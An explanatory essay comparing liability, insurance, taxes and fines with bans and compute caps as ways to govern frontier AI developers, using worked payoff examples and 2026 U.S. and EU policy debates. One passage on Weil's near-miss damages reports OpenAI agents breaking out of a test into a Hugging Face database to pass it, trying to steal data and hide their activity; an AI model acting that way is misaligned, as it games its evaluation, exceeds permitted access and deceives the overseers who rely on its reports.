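# How regulation shapes AI firms' incentives, compared with restricting development directly

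## What a rule can change: a developer's payoffs or the actions open to it

AI regulation consists of the laws and official rules governments use to try to limit harm from artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns developers, the firms that train advanced AI models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A government can leave a developer free to choose but change what each choice costs, by making the firm pay for damage, fining it, taxing it or requiring it to carry insurance. Or it can restrict the choices themselves, by banning certain systems, temporarily halting training or capping compute (the chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run AI models). Economists have compared the two approaches for decades, mostly for pollution and accidents, and much of their reasoning applies to AI.

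### Why a profitable launch can be a bad one

The case for either approach begins with externalities, which are harms or benefits that fall on people outside a decision and so do not enter the decision-maker's payoff. A firm's payoff is what it expects to gain from a choice after all costs, including penalties and damages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on AI risks, gives the example of a system that people use to make intimate images of others without their consent. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that is not part of the cost of developing the product. According to the survey, firms have even less reason to spend on safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

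Catastrophes are the extreme case. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which counts loss of human control over AI systems and severe misuse as catastrophes, argues that developers take the gains from building the most capable models but do not account for these risks when deciding whether to release or enlarge them. An anonymous expert, one of 272 in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), wrote that a developer could earn trillions from AI able to automate the whole economy, but that nobody would hold the firm liable for the deaths if that AI caused human extinction.

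In an illustrative example, a developer has a model ready and would earn $10 billion by launching it now. Without safety work, there is a 20 percent chance that the model does $50 billion in harm to other people. Safety work costs $2 billion and cuts that chance to 2 percent. If the firm pays for none of the harm, it earns $10 billion without the work and $8 billion with it, so it skips the work. This raises the expected harm to others (its size times its probability) from $1 billion to $10 billion. Society's payoff, meaning the firm's profit minus the expected harm to others, is therefore zero without the work and $7 billion with it.

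The firm need not bear the whole harm to choose a careful launch. If it bears a share *s*, a careless launch is worth 10 − 10*s* to it and a careful one 8 − *s*, so it chooses the careful launch once *s* exceeds two ninths, about 22 percent. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models the same kind of partial share, but for firms that adopt AI rather than develop it. Each firm in the model decides as a planner acting for all of society would, except that it counts only its private damages instead of all damages. This difference alone makes firms adopt the technology too early.

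Unlike a factory's smoke, the worst outcomes of AI would also harm the developer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) distinguishes its model from the usual externality because the catastrophe harms all the competing developers alike. Even so, a higher risk of catastrophe does not stop developers in that model from racing. A developer's owners and staff are also a tiny fraction of the people at risk, so self-preservation adds only a small part of the harm to the firm's payoff.

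### Incentive-based rules and direct restrictions

An incentive-based rule, such as liability for damage or a tax on risky models, leaves a choice open to the firm but changes what that choice costs or earns the firm. A direct restriction limits what a firm may build, how much compute it may use, or how fast capabilities may grow. The clearest example is a bill to ban superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.

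Rules also differ in whether they act on care or activity. Care is how safely a firm does something, and activity is whether it does it, how much and how fast. A driver takes care by keeping to a sensible speed, while the number of miles driven is activity. In the example, the developer's safety work is care and the launch is activity.

The comparison of instruments also includes a six-month delay, which costs the firm 3 in profit. Under a ban, nobody launches and nothing goes wrong. In the last column, the possible harm rises from 50 to 5,000 ($50 billion to $5 trillion).

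| What happens | Firm's profit if it pays for no harm | Society, harm of 50 | Society, harm of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now, no safety work | 10 | 0 | −990 |
| Launch now, with safety work | 8 | 7 | −92 |
| Six-month delay, no safety work | 7 | −3 | −993 |
| Six-month delay, with safety work | 5 | 4 | −95 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a harm of 50, a rule that gets the firm to do the safety work is worth 7, and a ban loses that value. A delay alone is worse than no rule, because the same risky model arrives six months late. A delay helps only if the firm uses it to do the safety work. If that work takes six months and cannot happen without the delay, the delay raises the value from 0 to 4.

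With a harm of 5,000, the ban is better, because a 2 percent chance of that harm is an expected loss of 100 and the launch earns only 8 after the safety work. The careful launch breaks even at a harm of 400, and above that the ban is better. Much better safety work could make launching worthwhile even at a harm of 5,000, but only if it reduced the chance of disaster to below 0.16 percent for a launch now, or below 0.1 percent for a launch after six months.

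Much therefore depends on how bad the worst outcome could be and whether a developer would spend extra time on safety, both of which are hard to establish in advance. In the economist Gans's model of two competing lines of research, the best form of regulation similarly depended on the size of the potential harm relative to the technology's benefits. Gans first wrote that rules that apply after the fact, especially liability, did better than advance restrictions in "most scenarios", but changed "most" to "many" in the revised version of the paper.

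The arithmetic is crude in places. It leaves out what users gain from the model beyond the price they pay, which would raise the value of every launch and leave the ban at 0. It treats a 2 percent chance of losing 5,000 as equal to a certain loss of 100, which a more cautious person would reject. It also assumes that no one anywhere builds a banned model.

### Does all regulation work through payoffs?

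Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, an essay against letting AI firms regulate themselves, that regulations "shape market incentives and social behaviors". A stronger and more disputable claim is that regulation works mainly by changing payoffs, which would make a ban and a tax fundamentally the same kind of intervention.

Taken formally, the stronger claim is nearly empty, because no rule enforced by a penalty could count against it. A ban needs a penalty behind it, and a firm that reasons only in money will break the ban if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, is less than the 10 it would earn. The ban can therefore be described as a price on launching, and any other rule with a penalty can be described as a price on breaking it. Physical prevention is the exception, because a firm cannot choose to launch if officials have seized its chips or cut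 the power to its data center.

One way to tell what a rule changes is to ask whether the firm can pay and proceed. The legal scholar Cooter, in *Prices and Sanctions?*, defines a price as a charge for doing what the law permits and a sanction as a punishment for doing what it forbids. Most motorists treat a parking fine as a price. The penalty for drunk driving is a sanction, and courts raise it for repeat offenders because drivers are not supposed to decide how much drunk driving is worth to them. A price depends on the harm done, whereas a sanction also depends on intent and repetition, and it makes the offender's costs jump as soon as conduct becomes illegal. By this test, a flat fee for launching an untested model would be a price even if the statute called it a fine.

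In the example, a charge equal to the expected harm would be 10 on a careless launch and 1 on a careful one. The firm would keep 0 from the careless launch and 7 from the careful one, so it would choose care. If the harm were 5,000, the correct charge on a careful launch would be 100, which no firm would pay to earn 8, so a correct charge and a ban would have the same result. The results differ when officials misjudge the harm. If they believe it is 50 when it is 5,000, they will charge 1 for a careful launch and the firm will go ahead, at a net loss to society of 92. The opposite mistake, banning a model that could do only 50 in harm, leads to a loss of 7. Charges also fail when a firm cannot pay them, since it can pay damages only up to the value of its assets.

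*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey of the economics of accident law, compares what the state must know to use each instrument. To set a tax, officials must estimate the expected harm. Under strict liability, where an injurer pays for any harm it causes, a court need only measure the harm that actually happened. To write a safety regulation, officials must also know what precautions cost and how well they work, or they will require the wrong ones. If only the state's need for information mattered, taxes and liability would nearly always be better than regulation, because the firm could use what it knows about its own costs and risks and the state would not have to find out.

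Developers do know more than governments about their models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they hold internal systems more capable than anything the public can use, and that outside researchers cannot afford to replicate their work. But this secrecy makes it hard to trace a harm to a particular design choice, which liability requires, and officials have little on which to base a tax when the catastrophe has never happened. To decide on a ban in the example, officials need only judge whether the worst outcome is above or below 400, which is still difficult but much easier than estimating its exact value.

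Acemoglu and Lensman found another reason why a restriction can be better when regulators know little. In their model, a separate tax for each sector can fully correct firms' choices, but setting it requires detailed knowledge of the damage in each sector. A single tax for all sectors slows adoption, but the sectors where firms themselves stand to lose least still adopt first, and these may be the ones where the public stands to lose most. Their example is AI-made disinformation, which could be profitable for social media platforms and disastrous for democracy. A temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors can change which sectors adopt first. They proved that some ban of this kind always improves on leaving firms alone if every firm bears less than the full damage.

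The remaining question is whether a rule acts on care or on activity. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, first worked out why this matters. Let *x* be what an injurer spends on care each time it does something risky, *p*(*x*) the resulting chance of an accident, and *h* the harm. The best level of care, *x*\*, minimizes the total *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. In the running example, this total is 10 without safety work and 3 with it, so the work is worth doing. The injurer should then continue the activity only as long as another round brings a benefit of at least *x*\* + *p*(*x*\*)*h*, which is 3.

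Strict liability makes the injurer pay that whole sum, so it gets both decisions right. Under a negligence rule, an injurer pays only if it took less care than the court requires. The firm therefore does the safety work, owes nothing if an accident follows, and faces a cost of 2 per launch, while society faces 3. The gap is the expected harm that remains after proper care. Suppose the firm has a second, minor model that would earn 2.5 before safety costs, with the same risks. The firm launches it and makes 0.5, while society loses 0.5. If an accident would cause 5,000 in harm, the gap between the firm's cost and society's grows from 1 to 100.

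Most safety regulation has the same weakness, in that it governs how much care a firm takes but not how much of the activity it does. In an example from Shavell's survey, a factory must fit smoke scrubbers, but the rule does not limit its output. A law that requires a developer to test its models is a direct order that affects care, while a ban or a compute cap is a direct order that affects activity. A tax on expected harm affects both but leaves the choice to the firm. The distinction between care and activity is therefore different from the one between incentive-based rules and direct restrictions, and it may matter more for very dangerous models.

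In the example, at a harm of 5,000, a firm that expects to bear just over 0.2 percent of the damage will do the safety work, but it will give up the launch only if it expects to bear more than 8 percent. Between those shares, the incentive looks successful because the firm has become careful, yet the firm still goes ahead with a launch that leaves society 92 worse off.

On these terms, the claim about payoffs is right for a tax or for liability, so long as the firm can pay, because the size of the charge decides what the firm does. It is a poor guide to a ban on something that even a careful firm should not do. Such a ban depends mostly on whether officials can detect and stop a forbidden project, and calculating the penalty more precisely adds little.

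### Motives other than money

Firms also act for reasons that fines and taxes don't affect. According to Cooter, people mostly obey a reasonable legal standard backed by a reasonable sanction, so the choice of standard may matter more than the exact penalty. To the extent that developers do the same, an account based only on payoffs understates how much a plain prohibition can change their behavior.

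Reputation is the motive closest to money, since a firm with a bad name loses customers. But developers partly share a reputation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) lists the damage that "an AI Three Mile Island" would do to the whole industry's name among the things that distort how much care developers take. The 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania did that kind of damage to nuclear power. Because a careless developer's rivals would bear part of the damage, each developer has too little reason to prevent it.

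Staff have some power of their own. Researchers who think a launch is reckless can argue against it or leave, and a developer that cannot easily replace them has to take that into account when it recruits. As the anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* observed, every employee of an AI developer is also under threat from the recklessness of all the other developers. This gives staff a reason to want rules that bind competitors, but it may do less to slow their own employer.

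A company's legal duties can also conflict with profit. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, which pledge to balance shareholders' interests with the public good. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis used Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter to explain to the Associated Press how this differs from an ordinary corporation. Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. A public benefit charter is meant to prevent that conflict. Anthropic has also pledged at least 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund. But experts told Ortutay that the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society, and Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test comes when public benefit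 "becomes costly".

Anthropic's preparations to sell shares to the public in November 2026 brought that test closer. The company's filing shows who can pause a release. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, urged investors to find out whether those people could still do so if the company missed a revenue target. Karpf thought Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was probably sincere about safety but put his commercial ambitions first, and was "not worried enough to delay going public".

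In the running example, a developer whose leaders care enough about safety to give up 2 will do the safety work without any rule. It would give up another 8 by staying out of the market, perhaps while rivals launch. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow its development of the most capable models unless the rest of the industry does the same.

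## Liability and insurance: making developers pay for harm

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. Victims enforce it by suing, mostly under tort law, the branch of private law that covers accidents and injuries. Under liability, developers judge for themselves how dangerous their models are, knowing that a court may later make them pay for a mistake.

### How damages enter a developer's decision

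A developer can treat lawsuits as one of the costs of a launch. The expected cost is the chance of an accident, multiplied by the chance that victims sue and win, multiplied by the damages the firm would pay. The firm chooses the level of safety that minimizes the sum of this cost and its safety spending, and launches if the model would earn more than that sum.

Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took too little care, so courts need a way to decide how much care is enough. The best-known test comes from a 1947 ruling by the American judge Learned Hand about a barge that had broken loose in New York harbor. A party is negligent under this test if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. In the running example, $2 billion of safety work cuts the chance of $50 billion in harm from 20 percent to 2 percent, which prevents $9 billion in expected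 harm. A developer that skips the work is therefore negligent and faces $10 billion in expected damages.

Negligence and strict liability both make safety work the cheaper choice, but only strict liability makes a careful firm pay for the harm that remains, which gives the firm a reason to launch fewer models, or none. A court applying negligence could in principle find that the launch itself was careless, but it would have to weigh all the model's benefits against all its risks, which judges seldom attempt. In car crash cases, for example, they consider how fast the driver was going but rarely whether the trip was worth making.

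"Strict liability" is a looser term in law than in economics. American courts apply it in nearly pure form to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. If an explosion damages a neighbor's house, the firm pays, however careful it was. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays only if its product was defective, and many American courts call a design defective only if a reasonable alternative would have been safer, which is close to Hand's test for negligence. A developer that sold the safest possible version of a very dangerous model might therefore owe nothing.

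The EU will apply strict product liability to standalone software from 9 December 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Victims will have to prove a defect, or persuade a court to presume one because the technology makes proof excessively difficult, but they will not have to prove that the developer was careless.

### Firms that cannot pay

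The calculation so far assumes that the firm can pay whatever it owes. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyzes firms that are judgment-proof, meaning they cannot pay for the harm they might cause. Such a firm will treat any accident that costs more than its assets as if it cost exactly its assets, because the victims bear the rest of the loss.

Let *A* be the assets from which the developer could pay damages. If *A* is smaller than the harm, then under strict liability a careless launch costs the firm 0.2*A* in expected damages and a careful one costs 2 + 0.02*A*. The firm does the safety work only if 0.18*A* is more than 2, so a firm with assets of less than about 11 does better by launching carelessly. Under negligence the threshold is slightly lower, at 10, because a firm that does the safety work owes no damages and so compares 2 with 0.2*A*. Shavell found that, in general,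 a shortage of assets weakens the incentive to take care, but by less under negligence than under strict liability.

When the possible harm is $5 trillion, these thresholds stay the same, since the firm still cannot lose more than it has. But even a careful launch is now a bad idea for society. The firm earns $8 billion from a careful launch and expects to pay 2% of its assets, so it gives up the launch only if its assets exceed $400 billion.

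| Rule | Assets needed before the firm does the safety work (harm of 50) | Assets needed before it gives up a careful launch (harm of 5,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | 10 | No amount is enough |
| Strict liability | 11 | 400 |
| Strict liability, if half of claims succeed and payment comes ten years later | No amount is enough | About 2,100 |

Liability can therefore lead a developer to take precautions well before it leads the developer to hold back, but only the cheaper precautions. Suppose the developer could spend another 2 to cut the remaining risk from 2 percent to 0.1 percent. At a harm of 5,000, this would save society 95. A firm with assets of 12 would save only 0.23 in expected damages, so it would not spend the money. Its assets would have to exceed 105 for the extra work to pay for itself.

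Even a very valuable developer may fail the higher test, which depends on how much victims could collect after a catastrophe. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has a market value in the trillions of dollars, but that is investors' estimate of future profits, and much of it would vanish if the company's own model caused the catastrophe. A large company can also put its riskiest work in a subsidiary that owns very little.

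### Harms that escape the courts

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) gives two reasons to favor liability over safety rules. Firms usually know more than officials about their own risks, and courts act only when harm occurs, whereas inspectors must check every firm. The paper also gives two reasons to favor regulation. A firm may be unable to pay for the harm it causes, or it may never be sued because the harm is spread over many people, appears years later or is hard to trace to a source. Both problems are serious for catastrophic AI accidents.

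A victim must first prove causation. In a cyberattack that uses an AI model, the developer's training, the attacker's instructions, a customer's settings and the victim's own weak passwords may all contribute. If the attacker ran a downloaded copy of the model, the developer may have no record of what happened. Courts must then decide how to divide the damages. One commenter on *Principles for product liability with application to AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that strict liability for a single party would remove everyone else's reason to take precautions. Another asked whether the policy being discussed implied that the September 11 attacks should have bankrupted Boeing. Economists usually answer the first objection by proposing to reduce or eliminate the injurer's liability when the victim was careless. This does little about deliberate attackers such as hijackers, who don't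 intend to pay damages.

Delay weakens the incentive further. The AI researcher Gary Marcus told a Senate hearing in 2023 that litigation can take a decade or more. A firm that discounts future costs at 10 percent a year values a payment due in ten years at about 39 percent of its size. If victims also win only half the time, the firm counts each dollar of harm as 19 cents, which is less than the 22 percent share needed to make the safety work worthwhile in the running example. No firm would then do the work, however rich, as the last row of the table shows. Judges can partly correct this by adding interest and by doubling damages in cases that only half of the victims win. Neither remedy would work for human extinction, which would leave no plaintiff or court.

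The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way to charge developers for risking harm so large that no court could collect the damages, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI accident is small enough for the developer to pay for but shows that something much worse could have happened, Weil would let courts add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's own loss, to account for the catastrophe the developer risked. If *E* is the expected harm for which no court could ever collect damages, and *q* is the chance of a smaller accident that reveals the same danger, the extra award should be *E*/*q*.

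For the careful launch with a possible harm of 5,000, *E* is 100, so if the chance of a revealing accident is 20 percent, the award should be 500. Few firms could pay that, but the award can deter a firm even if it can't pay in full. A firm with a 20 percent chance of losing all its assets will give up a launch that earns 8 once those assets exceed 40. This threshold is a tenth of its former level because the firm now has to pay after a revealing accident, which is more likely than the harm itself.

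Weil's proposal might apply to an incident from the summer of 2026. According to *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026), OpenAI agents broke out of a test and into a database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in order to pass the test. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that around 1,200 agents took part and that they tried to steal data and hide their activity. Ordinary damages would cover Hugging Face's losses. Under Weil's proposal, a court would also consider what agents capable of this might have done elsewhere.

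The court would need to estimate *E*, as officials struggle to do when they set a tax, though the court would at least have an actual accident to study. American law is a more immediate obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional, and an award on Weil's scale could be thousands of times that compensation. Courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, a requirement Weil would drop.

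A firm that faces a bill of $500 billion for a near miss also has a strong reason to hide it. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators in September 2026 that the law did not require AI firms to report when hackers or hostile powers got into their most advanced models, as 葉 reported. Near-miss damages would therefore probably need a reporting duty, which is ordinary regulation. A sufficiently sudden catastrophe might also happen without a near miss beforehand.

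### Insurance as a private regulator

Insurance can cover some of the damages that a firm's own assets cannot. Suppose a developer has assets of 5 and could cause harm of 50, and safety work costing 2 would cut the chance of that harm from 20% to 2%. Without insurance, the developer will skip the work, because it expects to pay 1 in damages without the work and 2.1 in damages and safety costs with it. If lawmakers require it to insure against the full 50, an insurer that charges only enough to cover its expected payouts will set the premium at 10 without the safety work and 1 with it. The developer will then do the work and pay 3 in total.

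The firm would not buy such a policy voluntarily because, as Shavell pointed out in the 1986 paper, a firm with few assets would be paying mostly to cover losses that would otherwise fall on strangers. The insurer must also be able to see whether the firm has done the work. If it can't, it has to charge the same premium either way, and the firm saves 2 by doing nothing. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss.

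*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* turns this into a general model. It starts with an ideal world in which liability leads firms to take the right amount of care, then adds the distortions that move care away from that level, the moral hazard that insurance creates, and the steps insurers take to limit their losses. Insurers can price each client's risk separately, leave the client to pay the first part of any loss, inspect its practices, refuse to cover it, or reject its claims if it broke the policy's terms. They can also fund safety research and lobby for stricter laws. Insurance reduces harm overall only if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

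In this model, insurance can do more good where liability was working badly beforehand. Liability may work badly because a firm can't pay for the harm it causes, or because its executives are overconfident or expect the government to rescue them. Competition can also distort spending, because safety research has high upfront costs and rivals can use the results for free. An insurer that covers all the major developers would not have this last problem, since research that makes any of them safer reduces its own payouts.

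According to the paper, insurance is likely to help little with small risks or with harm to a product's own customers, because customers punish a firm that sells them dangerous products. Bystanders can't punish the firm this way, and catastrophic harm to them is the risk that firms misjudge most.

The paper finds most of these distortions among leading AI developers and concludes that insurers could make them considerably safer, but that the market won't do this on its own. It recommends requiring a few major developers to insure against the catastrophic risks that policies typically exclude, rather than requiring many firms to insure against ordinary risks. This coverage would preferably come from a single specialized mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. The paper would ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by the one firm they cover, because such a firm is in effect insuring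 itself. It also favors making one party responsible regardless of fault, so that the insurer knows whose behavior to monitor.

Nuclear power offers a partial precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators must carry private insurance and contribute to a common fund after a large accident. The act also caps the industry's total liability, so victims or taxpayers would bear any losses above the cap.

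Insurers' past conduct gives reason for doubt. The paper cites critics who found that insurers underpriced risk to win market share, helped clients comply only superficially and even encouraged them to hide information. A single insurer would have no rivals to undercut, but it would also lack the competition that keeps insurers alert. The paper's author, Cristian Trout, has a stake in the question as an employee of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research.

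The size of the worst case is a harder problem to solve. To stop the careful launch when the possible harm is 5,000, the premium has to exceed 8, so the policy has to cover more than 400. Aon, an insurance broker, put the total capital of the world's reinsurers, the firms that insure insurers, at roughly $700 billion at the end of 2024. The policy would take more than half of that capital, which reinsurers could not commit to one AI model. With a smaller policy, the developer pays its premium, does the safety work and launches anyway.

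### How firms have responded to lawsuits

The best evidence that liability changes what firms develop comes from medicine. Around 1990, jaw implants made by a small company, Vitek, began to fail, and Vitek went bankrupt. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon in the implants and earned a few cents from each one. DuPont defeated the claims, but only after years of expensive litigation, and large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

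In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after the lawsuits. Implant patenting fell by roughly a third relative to the rest, but they found no significant effect on patenting in the materials themselves. DuPont and its peers had stopped supplying implant makers, who were a risky and unprofitable group of customers.

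An AI developer resembles DuPont in some ways. It sells a general-purpose input to thousands of firms and earns little from each use compared with the damage one use could do. If it responded to liability as the chemical companies did, it would withdraw from uses such as medical advice but keep building larger models. The implant cases also show how a judgment-proof firm can shift liability to its suppliers. Once Vitek had no money, the lawyers sued DuPont, which did.

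Liability does not always discourage invention. In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Galasso and Luo found that medical device patenting fell in American states after they limited the liability of doctors and hospitals. One explanation is that the risk of lawsuits leads hospitals to buy equipment that makes mistakes less likely. For AI, the equivalent would be a market for tools that monitor models or make them more reliable.

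Lawsuits over chatbots are more relevant but harder to interpret. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company announced extra protections for minors and pop-up messages directing users to a crisis line. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let the case proceed and treated the app as a product for the purposes of Garcia's claims. This mattered because American courts had often doubted that software was a product. In October 2025, Character.AI said it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters.

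OpenAI reacted similarly after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT before killing himself, sued the company in August 2025. On the day of the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken over long conversations. It introduced parental controls about five weeks later, and announced plans to estimate users' ages and to send sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer before answering.

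It is hard to say how much of this the lawsuits caused. During the same months, the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots and California passed a law on them. Senators introduced a bill to ban such chatbots for minors the day before Character.AI announced its own restriction. Bad publicity would have hurt both companies even if nobody had sued. Still, the timing suggests the suits helped, at least in getting OpenAI to act within weeks.

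These were also good conditions for liability, because the victims could be identified, the conversations left a written record, and OpenAI could afford the damages. Most of the changes were precautions. Character.AI went further and gave up a whole group of users by turning away minors, but even that decision didn't address how capable the underlying models should become.

A more speculative example of lost activity comes from cars. BMW and Mercedes won approval in Germany in 2024 for systems that let drivers take their eyes off the road, then paused them in 2026 in favor of systems that drivers must supervise. The carmakers blamed costs. Kessler (2026), in *The Real AI Fear*, a Wall Street Journal column, argued that the real reason was liability, since a court would probably blame the manufacturer for a crash unless the driver was supposed to be supervising. This explanation is Kessler's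 guess, but if it is right, liability halted the use of systems that regulators had approved.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

Kessler used the example to argue that liability is much better than regulation at making companies safe. Several people close to the Trump administration had been saying much the same. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for AI firms to slow their progress, with the government helping them coordinate. David Sacks, the White House AI czar until that March, replied that Anthropic and OpenAI were free to slow down on their own. Constantin reported that Sacks told them to stop asking for an exemption from antitrust law and for an approval process that would supersede product liability. Sacks thought product liability and market pressure already disciplined them.

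Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the companies of wanting protection from lawsuits as well. In an interview quoted by Pringle, he imagined AI companies warning of a 10 percent chance of extinction while asking the government to relieve them of liability, and he refused to give them a "liability shield". "They can slow down any time they want to," Bessent said. This is a sound reason not to excuse developers from paying for ordinary accidents, but a weak plan for preventing extinction, because nobody could make developers pay after it happened.

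Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, agreed that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause but saw no reason why liability should rule out regulation. Aviation has both, and Marcus doubted that flying would be safe without detailed rules on matters such as design. Marcus also suggested that investors such as Sacks might be protecting their own holdings.

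The essay describes an exchange between Senator Josh Hawley and Marcus at the 2023 hearing. Hawley thought a new agency would end up serving the industry it was meant to regulate, and proposed letting people sue instead. When Marcus objected that courts were too slow and that existing law had gaps, Hawley answered that "the threat of litigation is a powerful tool". Hawley had a point, because firms weigh expected damages when making decisions, and slow courts reduce that weight without removing it. By 2026 Hawley was backing both lawsuits and government oversight, including a bill for the Department of Energy to test advanced models.

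Not all opponents of regulation favor liability. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas called for a federal moratorium on state rules. He argued that a patchwork of state liability laws would stifle innovation and hurt small developers, and that judges lack the technical knowledge to apply the laws consistently. LawAI, a legal research group, replied that Frazier underestimated both the limits of federal regulation and the particular strengths of liability.

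In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that regulation should add to existing liability, and that complying with the new rules should not by itself protect firms from lawsuits. Shavell reached the same conclusion about compliance in 1984. Officials write a rule for a typical firm, so if obeying it were a complete defense, a firm with unusually dangerous products would have no reason to do more. Rules also constrain firms that liability doesn't influence because they are too poor to pay damages or too hard to sue.

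Amodei also proposed a negligence rule, under which developers would pay when they fail to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault. This rule suits a company that believes it is more careful than its rivals, and it would never make that company pay for the risk that remains in a careful launch. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a generally critical review, agreed that liability was vital but said it was not enough on its own because "the incentives do not line up".

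Congress had several liability proposals to choose from. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced a bill on 1 October to make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). According to 葉, a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. This is also a test of care, so a developer with reasonable safeguards could release as many capable agents as it liked.

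The criminal penalties could matter more than the damages. Murphy said that executives might go to prison, which could happen even if the company had no money to pay damages. But prosecutors may struggle to use hacking laws that require proof of intent, because that standard was written for human offenders. Ohm raised this problem at the hearing on rogue agents and urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

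A week later Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The act could raise the chance that victims sue and win, which is the factor that most weakens liability when causation is hard to prove. Meanwhile, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that combined the two sides of the dispute. It would impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It would also override state AI laws. Since most American tort law is state law, the wording of that clause could decide whether the bill increases or reduces developers' liability.

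## Safety standards, audits and fines

Safety standards are precautions that a government requires developers to take. Officials or auditors check for them, and a firm that skipped them owes a fine even if its model never does any damage. This makes standards useful where liability is weak, for instance when victims are scattered or the firm couldn't pay for the harm. But the fines in current AI laws are mostly small compared with what a developer could save by breaking a demanding standard.

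### When a breach pays

The basic calculation comes from the economist Gary Becker, who in 1968 analyzed crime as a choice with an expected penalty. A firm that cares only about money will break a standard if doing so saves more than the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. In the running example, skipping the safety work saves $2 billion. If officials catch and fine one offender in four, the fine has to exceed $8 billion to deter the firm.

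California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, was the first American law on the safety of frontier models (the most capable ones), according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which have a maximum of $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

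The EU's AI Act has larger fines. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine those developers a year later. The maximum is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Law | Maximum fine | Chance of a fine needed to outweigh a saving of $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | Impossible (would take 2,000 fines) |
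| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | Impossible (would take 2,000 fines) |
| RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | Impossible (would take 667 fines) |
| EU AI Act, revenue of $20 billion | $600 million | Impossible (would take more than three fines) |
| EU AI Act, revenue of $400 billion | $12 billion | 17 percent |

Alphabet had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, so the European fine could deter it even if most breaches went unpunished. A developer with revenue below about $67 billion would profit from a breach even if it were certain to pay the maximum fine, though its model could be just as dangerous as Alphabet's. The maximum fine depends on the company's size rather than on the saving or the harm, which both depend on the model.

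California's SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have capped the fine for a first violation at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. That fine could have matched the $2 billion saving only if the computing power cost at least $20 billion.

The table also assumes that the law requires the $2 billion of safety work. SB 53 requires that work only if the developer promised it in its own framework, so a developer that promised less can legally skip it.

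A smaller fine can be enough if the firm already expects to pay some damages. Safety work prevents $9 billion in expected harm, so a firm that bears 20 percent of the harm saves $1.8 billion in damages, which leaves $200 million of the work's cost for the fine to cover. A European fine of $600 million would then be enough if the chance of paying it were more than one in three. A fine of $1 million could still change the decision only of a firm that expected to bear between about 22.21 and 22.22 percent of the harm.

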